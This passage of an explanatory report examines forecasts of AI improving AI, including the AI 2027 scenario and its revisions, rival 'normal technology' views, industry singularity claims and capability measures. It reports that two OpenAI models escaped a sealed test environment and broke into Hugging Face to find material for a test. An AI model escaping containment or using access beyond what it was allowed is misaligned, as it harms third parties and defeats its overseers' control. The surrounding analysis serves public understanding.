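| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

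Small improvements give earlier warning because there are so many of them that the randomness averages out. Each one speeds up later arrivals by only 0.4 per cent, but the observer can decide when progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months to arrive, and by then progress is more than eleven times as fast as at the start.

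Large improvements also make the blow-up date less predictable. If each improvement doubles A, the middle 90 per cent of dates runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months, even if r is known exactly. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes a year to prepare must begin while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun at the outset would be too late to meet that requirement.

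Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, that observers who did not know the initial pace might need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If observers did not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number would be enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as none. It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error, but neither number is a count of new ideas.

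The test also compares only two accounts. A positive result would rule out steady growth but not show whether growth was heading for an infinity or following one of Ord's finite paths.

### What researchers can test now

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the adoption of modern programming languages or spreadsheets. Both groups expect AI to make researchers more productive, so faster progress would not show which group is right.

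That limits what one can conclude from the best current measurement. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This is good evidence of acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. The finding is weak evidence about r, because replacing people with machines speeds up research whatever the value of r.

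Automation could have large effects even if r is well below 1. Suppose automation makes progress ten times faster overnight and r is 0.727, the bottom of the interval in Chan and colleagues' paper. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 21 per cent longer than the last. Efficiency would still double about 12 times, a 4,000-fold improvement, in about 19 months before progress slowed to its old pace. In the early months, this would be hard to tell from the start of an explosion.

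Tom Davidson, who helped develop the network model, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings made him think it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He also breaks the loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Researchers can study each link separately, as Kremer did with the link from people to ideas.

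Several quantities in these models are measurable today. Companies could run the experiments on λ and β and publish the rate of efficiency progress that matters most in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast AI is improving. Ord would add generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

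Another possible test is whether AI is getting better at improving AI, and not only at other tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, warns that a series of better systems does not show that AI is getting better at this, because a fixed method can produce them all. A direct test would be to give an older and a newer AI system the same model to improve, with the same time and computing power, and compare the results.

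Nobody can test the complete loop yet, because people still do part of the research and companies keep adding computers. Once AI does all the research and the supply of computers is fixed, or researchers can correct for both factors, each doubling of software efficiency should take about 24 per cent less time than the one before, according to the central estimates. If r is below 1, each should take longer. Clearly increasing times over a few doublings would count against the central estimates. Decreasing times would support them over the range observed, but no finite number of doublings could show that r will stay above 1 or that generation times will keep falling.

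## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) dates nearly every step of its scenario, whereas the models of AI improving AI give no date for when machines will take over the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned it into a story. A similar story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

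*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Alexander summarises the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, and the resulting intelligence explosion reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The most important milestone, the superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the machines kill everyone and one in which people slow down in time.

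The year in *AI 2027* was not its authors' median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. The authors later described 2027 as their modal year, the single most likely one. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability after that year.

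### How the model turned time horizons into a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power.

The simpler of their two models starts from METR's time horizons, but at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50 per cent. By that measure, the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. The forecasters then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. They assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its figure of 3.5 months for the period since 2024.

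For the next input, the shape of the curve, Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that every doubling would take 4.5 months, a 45 per cent chance that each would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a 10 per cent chance that each would take 10 per cent more. The program then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. It repeated the calculation many times with different random inputs.

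The forecast date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. At 2,000 working hours a year, a ten-year horizon is 80,000 times as long as a 15-minute one, or about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years after 73 months, in 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it reaches ten years after 37 months, in the spring of 2028.

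### Infinity after 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the program line by line. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that the second curve is a geometric series. After n doublings, the time elapsed in months is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to no more than 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The 45 months is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks (4.5/0.1), so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon.

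The table uses Lifland's ten-year requirement and changes only the starting horizon.

| Starting horizon | Months to ten years, exponential | Months to ten years, super-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 | 35.0 |
| 15 minutes | 73 | 36.9 |
| 1 second | 117 | 42.1 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 44.8 |

An AI limited to tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second can do nothing. Yet on the super-exponential curve, it would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than an AI that starts with 15-minute tasks, compared with over 13 years later on the exponential curve.

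A Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The median moved because most of the probability was on the other two growth curves, which respond to the starting value. The peak came from the super-exponential runs and barely moved. This matters because the forecasters defended 2027 as the most likely year, and the current level of AI had less influence on the most likely year than on any other feature of the forecast.

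METR's measurements did matter to the result, because they bear on the length of the first doubling. If it takes 2.5 months, the projection reaches infinity after 25 months, and if it takes 9, after 90. But the 10 per cent reduction in each successive doubling time matters just as much. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the projection reaches infinity after 90 months if the reduction is 5 per cent and after 30 if it is 15. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the reduction at 10 per cent in every run without deriving it from anything.

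The figure could hardly have come from past data. titotal fitted two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. Waiting a year or two for more data does not help much either. With the central values and no speed-up from AI research, the 80 per cent horizon in November 2026 should be about five and a half hours on the exponential curve and 12 hours on the super-exponential one. A different set of test tasks could produce a gap of that size.

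AI 2027 gives a reason for expecting each doubling of task length to get easier. People who can manage a one-month project probably need few new skills for a two-month project, but going from one day to two may require more. titotal doubted that this held for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Even if the reason is sound, it supports some acceleration, not this particular curve.

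### The second model

AI 2027 favored a more complicated model. It starts with the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and then adds the months needed to cross each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. For example, Lifland allowed 3 months for learning to handle large codebases and 6 for learning to work without ready-made tests.

titotal found that the program never used the curve the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster had typed in a date. The write-up did list those dates, but a reader could easily have thought that the fitted curve produced them.

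The model adds up people's judgements, so different people got very different answers from it. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch allowed 11 months for large codebases and 18 for working without tests. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that their median was 2032, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic and 2028 for Lifland.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They withdrew one argument for super-exponential growth, which turned out to count against it. They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not come from the model. Its caption gave each doubling as 15 per cent easier instead of 10. Alexander and Kokotajlo had been comparing new AI systems with the graph, but a system that matched its curve was not evidence for the forecast.

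The AI 2027 team did not concede the main point. They argued that nobody has data on some of the most important quantities, so a forecaster must either estimate them by judgement or leave them out, which is also a judgement. They thought their model was the least bad one available and challenged critics to build a better one.

This is a reasonable defence of using the model, but a weaker one of how they presented it. Readers who saw simulations, code and several research supplements could easily have mistaken the dates for measurements. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

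They reported a bug at the same time. The program was supposed to start with AI speeding up research by about 10 per cent and let only that extra speed grow, but it let the total speed grow instead. In their example, halfway to the superhuman coder, research should have run at 1.87 times its normal pace, but the program had it at 3.06 times. The error had brought the median forward by about nine months. titotal had noticed a symptom of the bug six months before they reported it. When run backwards, the formula made AI research in 2022 much slower than normal, which made no sense. The corrected formula never gives a pace below normal, however far back one runs it.

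### Five changes of date

Lifland had already begun revising before titotal's critique appeared, and the group has changed its dates repeatedly since.

| When | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland's two model medians for a superhuman coder move from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030 | Feedback on the model |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one | AI expected to speed up research less before coding is fully automated |
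| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence over three months |
| August 2026 | The same median moves to November 2027 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestones changed too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This definition drops the superhuman coder's requirement of 30 times the staff at 30 times the speed. The last row of the table uses a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, so the table's dates do not form a single series.

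Between the second and third changes, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Extending that pace puts the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They chose to average over categories, although averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75 per cent. Kurzweil, by contrast, counted near misses as correct when he graded his own predictions. By July 2026, more data had raised the 65 per cent estimate to about 75 per cent.

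An average of this kind combines very different measures. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were fairly close to the predictions, but the speed-up that AI gave to AI research, on which everything in the scenario after 2026 depends, was only about 17 per cent of the predicted figure.

By August the group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: it is unclear what horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and disagreement over whether the trend is super-exponential leads to vastly different dates. titotal had made a similar argument a year earlier.

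Their new preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

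Here the forecast date depends on the starting value for uplift, as it should. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, while starting from 4, the estimate from Anthropic's staff, gives autumn 2027. Measuring uplift properly could narrow the range by a year or more.

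The three authors still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070.

### November 2026

METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, and estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the central measurement, a combined score on many tests, most of which have checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed, but stressed that this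 was very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

The forecasters had not expected this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The update also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario, although the February grading had found it far behind. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

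They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives the middle of 2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That last result deserves little weight because the matching runs were a small and extreme part of the model's output, and if the model was wrong about the acceleration, its unusual runs may also be wrong about what follows. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

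Outsiders disagreed about how far to revise their forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had published it in July, before METR's result. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration.

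Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about the next step, from an automated AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything. People who expect that step to be slow usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and METR's measurements give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

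### Did the revisions follow rules?

The group's revisions followed the evidence reasonably well. In 2025 it moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that forecasters simply postpone a failed prediction or talk up an approaching one. The group gave a reason for each change and published figures that embarrassed it.

But the forecasters had no rule for converting evidence into dates. Before the grading, nobody had written down how far a pace of 65 per cent should move the median. Each author chose weights for the methods in August, and the group added more methods in November. An author who disliked the new dates could have chosen other weights without breaking any commitment.

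The closest thing to a rule was the model's August probability of an acceleration by November. Because of it, the forecasters could be surprised by an outside measurement, and they admitted within a week that they had been. The revision will count as progressive by Lakatos's standard if its new predictions come true, and the most important of them is due at the end of 2027. Until then, the largest change in the series rests mainly on one heavily redacted report about one company, in which the share due to AI is a guess.

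### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguished new AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. For example, factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

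Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that more intelligence would always bring much more power. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple tools, at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their interests. This prediction could prove wrong, and anyone can test it with a tournament.

On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still deny that this must end in superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable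 answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Recent progress in capabilities favours the AI Futures Project more than its critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records in geopolitics, underestimated progress most, and AI experts also expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. These results do not settle the dispute, because society could still absorb AI slowly even if AI improves very fast on tests.

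### Where the two sides predict different things

Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint list of agreements with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. Both sides expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon but accepted that AI might still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. These last two points come close to an agreed test, but they include no date or measurement.

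The table sets out what each account implies for the rest of the decade, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Observation | *AI 2027* and its revisions | *AI as Normal Technology* and its restatement | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates current benchmarks | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI automates AI research | Likely in 2027 | Possible | Weakly |
| AI then beats top experts at nearly everything | Soon afterwards, perhaps before 2028 | No, or much later | Strongly |
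| Open-ended work lags behind checkable work | Not for long | Yes, and the gap may grow | Strongly |
| Superhuman AI transforms the whole economy | Within a year or two | Over decades, if at all | Strongly, but late |
| AI far outperforms trained teams at forecasting and persuasion | Yes, with superintelligence | No | Strongly |

The second row is now much less useful as a test. In 2025, an AI system that did AI research by itself would have seemed to vindicate Kokotajlo and his colleagues, but the restatement allows for such a system. It is now more useful to observe how long AI takes to go from automating AI research to outperforming experts at open-ended work in medicine, law or management. In the scenario, this takes months. If a company automates its research in 2027 and AI still does poorly at such work two years later, the scenario's account of the intelligence explosion will have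 failed, even though its date for the automated researcher was right. If AI outperforms the experts within months, the claim that AI is a normal technology will have failed.

Outsiders may struggle to test whether a company would rather dismiss its researchers than give up its AI, because the company may never face that choice and can keep its best systems private. The lag in open-ended work is easier to observe, provided both sides choose the tasks and judges beforehand, which they have not done.

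A public record of forecasts would help. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey in which people predicted the year's developments. The 2026 survey asks about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The uplift answers will bear directly on the dispute, but the rest mostly concern things both sides expect to rise.

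### Clark's one-line forecast

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no humans involved happening by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, so it can be given a Brier score, which will be 0.16 if the event happens by the deadline and 0.36 if it does not.

*AI 2027* could never be scored that way as a whole. A story of twenty steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, has only a 12 per cent chance of being right throughout. Lifland accepts this trade-off and thinks the detail is worth it. The detail also allowed critics to find a faulty curve within three months, and Lifland and his coauthors to find within a year that events were running behind the scenario. Before 2029, readers can check only whether Clark has changed the number in his forecast.

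Its wording could still cause a dispute. If AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and train their successors while a few employees approve the budget, Clark could count that as research with no humans involved, and a critic could disagree.

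## The statements of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Clark's forecast has a deadline, so readers will eventually know whether it was right. Other leaders of AI companies have claimed that the singularity is already under way or about to start, which is bolder and harder to check. The table lists the main statements by Elon Musk (whose company xAI makes the Grok models), Sam Altman (head of OpenAI), and Demis Hassabis (head of Google DeepMind).

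| Date | Speaker | Words | Sense the words need | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." | A point of no return or a limit on prediction | None |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | Early self-improvement | AI speeds up AI research, and scientists say they are two or three times as productive |
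| May 2026 | Hassabis | AI is the singularity "in embryo" (translated) | An early stage of any of the senses | None reported |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity." | Unclear | None in the remark itself |
| Late July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity." | AI that exceeds people | Break-ins by AI systems and newly solved mathematical problems |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." | Superintelligence | In another post that day, a claimed 25-fold gain in the safety of self-driving software |
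| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "we are on the eve of the singularity" | Change too fast to follow, still to come | AI discoveries, and companies with two or three founders and huge fleets of AI agents |

Musk's first statement appears in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who disputes the statement. Hassabis's remark comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026). The source for Musk's November posts is weaker. In *Welcome to the Singularity*, srmanuel (2026) copied them from a news site to a forum.

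None of these statements requires anything to become infinite. Altman (2025) makes the most modest claim. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says this differs from an AI rewriting its own code unaided.

### Past the horizon, inside, or on the eve

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return. A traveller crosses it before reaching the singularity at the centre and, if the black hole is large enough, notices nothing unusual at the crossing. Altman's statements of June 2025 (past the event horizon) and December 2026 (on the eve of the singularity) are therefore compatible. His statement of July 2026 (in the singularity) is consistent with the June statement but contradicts the December one, unless the meaning of "singularity" changed in between.

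Klainerman takes the event horizon to be a point of no return. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman now thinks AI companies need common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Such limits make sense only if people can still slow the process down, so on Klainerman's reading they conflict with Altman's essay. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reads the phrase more modestly, as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and thought new research supported Altman.

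Journalists reporting the July remark also defined the singularity in different ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to progress that may be hard to control. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) describes it as AI that surpasses people. AlphaEvolve arguably met the self-improvement part of ABC's definition in May 2025, when it reduced the training time of the models it ran on, but it was far from surpassing people in general. Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

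Much of the July discussion concerned a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the platform. According to ABC News, the models were looking for material that would help them complete the test. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The break-in is good evidence that AI can hack and that companies can fail to contain it, but it is hardly evidence about whether AI improves itself.

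### The replies of Seth, Crowcroft and Marcus

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* collects replies from three sceptics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to treating the feeling of a turning point as evidence. He says that from any point on an exponential curve, growth looks "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". A quantity that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large in ten years and was 1/1,024 as large ten years ago. This is as true in 1990 as in 2026, so an observer in either year could conclude that the takeoff was just beginning.

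Altman agrees with Seth about the curve, writing that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He uses this to explain why living through the singularity will feel manageable, whereas Seth uses it to argue that no one can tell from the inside that a singularity has started. Seth is right about a pure exponential, but on a hyperbola the doubling times shrink towards a particular date. Observers should therefore check whether doubling times are falling, not how steep the curve looks.

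Seth also says that a singularity must be "good at everything and change everything", and that AI is still weak at common-sense reasoning and at acting in the physical world. This is a fair objection to Musk's claim of "unequivocal" superintelligence. It is less effective against claims of an intelligence explosion, because an AI that was bad at physical tasks could still be very good at AI research.

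Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames the Hugging Face break-in on incompetent security. He says engineers routinely build sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, that would have prevented it. He accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but compares this to earlier tools that helped people make better tools, from flint to compilers. Compilers did make programmers much more productive without starting an intelligence explosion, but programmers still chose which programs to write, and AI agents now make some of those choices.

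Crowcroft also accuses the companies of talking nonsense to keep the hype going. They have a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to want independent evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the idea that AI has passed the singularity "laughable". He takes the term to mean a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for him must match human experts at everything. He points to ten tasks that he devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage as a test of AGI. In December 2024 the two bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027. The second column gives an assessment at the end of 2026, not an official ruling on the bet.

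| Task | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Unclear |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably |
| Write short biographies without inventing anything | Probably, with good sources to hand |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Not shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear, since a single invented case is a failure |
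| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Probably, for some kinds of program |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize | Not shown |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Not shown |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize | Unclear, since the best candidates are in mathematics, which has no Nobel |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form computers can check | Yes |

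Even if Brundage wins every unclear case, the total is seven, one short of what he needs, and he has a year left. The video-game task has the most relevant published measurement. In July 2026 the best AI system scored 30.2 per cent on the latest ARC-AGI test, a set of unfamiliar visual problems on which people score close to 100 per cent.

These tasks test whether AI matches people in every area, so they are more relevant to Musk's claim than to Altman's. AI could take over AI research completely without being able to write a good screenplay, and an AI that completed all ten tasks might still improve its successors only slowly.

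### Time horizons and Ord's infinity

METR's time horizon is the measurement people cite most often in this dispute. METR gives skilled people and AI systems the same tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each AI system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent.

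METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

This is very fast progress, but it doesn't clearly show the shrinking doubling times that distinguish hyperbolic growth from exponential growth. *AI 2027* was already using a METR doubling time of 3.5 months for the period since 2024. METR has changed the tasks since then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, on this measure, AI may have kept improving at the rate it had reached before anyone said that the singularity had begun.

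Ord's point that a system with an infinite time horizon might still lack important abilities follows from what the time horizon measures. It resembles what engineers call the mean time between failures. The table shows how an AI system's time horizon depends on its chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, assuming that chance is constant.

| Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | Success on a one-hour task | Time horizon |
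|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 hour |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 27 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

Real systems don't fail at such a steady rate, but the general pattern still holds. Between the second row and the last, the same improvement appears as a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the success rate and a rise from 27 hours to infinity in the horizon. A system in the last row would do every task of the tested kind perfectly, but it could still be poor at other kinds of task.

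Ord borrows from physics the distinction between an essential singularity, which is there however one measures, and a coordinate singularity, which results from the choice of measure. His example is the event horizon of a black hole. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description became infinite at the horizon, and physicists took decades to show that nothing infinite happens there. An infinite time horizon would likewise be a coordinate singularity.

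Musk's evidence about driving has this weakness too. If a self-driving car crashes one twenty-fifth as often, its average distance between crashes rises 25-fold, and if it never crashes, the distance is infinite. Such a car would save many lives, but its software would not need any ability except driving.

Ord also doubts that longer horizons alone would produce an explosion, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how quickly it can build a better system. Much recent progress also came from training on problems whose answers a program can check. On other problems, performance may level off while the measured horizon keeps rising.

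### The Epoch index and freelance work

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that has solved an easy benchmark completely and one that has barely started on a hard benchmark are difficult to compare directly, so Epoch estimates the capability C of each model and the difficulty D of each benchmark together. It assumes that the expected score is

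1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

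An index of this kind is a better guide than any single test, because a company can't easily raise it by training for one benchmark. But the points have no meaning outside the formula. As with chess ratings, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so when points grow steadily, the odds grow exponentially. The index also can't cover abilities for which nobody has written a benchmark.

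*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to ordinary work. It tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025.

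*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026. The same table gives about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. The odds of success rose about 27-fold over the year, from 1 success for every 39 failures to 7 successes for every 10 failures.

This is probably the hardest number to reconcile with Musk's claim, because an unequivocal superintelligence should not lose to freelancers on 59 per cent of their own projects. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since a second freelancer might not always match the first one's work either. But it favours AI in other ways, because each project comes with a complete brief and the agent does not have to find clients, clear up misunderstandings or take responsibility for the result over several years. The index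 also leaves out all physical work.

### Agent-workdays and timed developers

The time horizon, the Epoch index and the Remote Labor Index measure what AI can do. Altman's claim of "larval" self-improvement is about how much AI speeds up research, and testing it requires data from inside AI companies or experiments on people at work.

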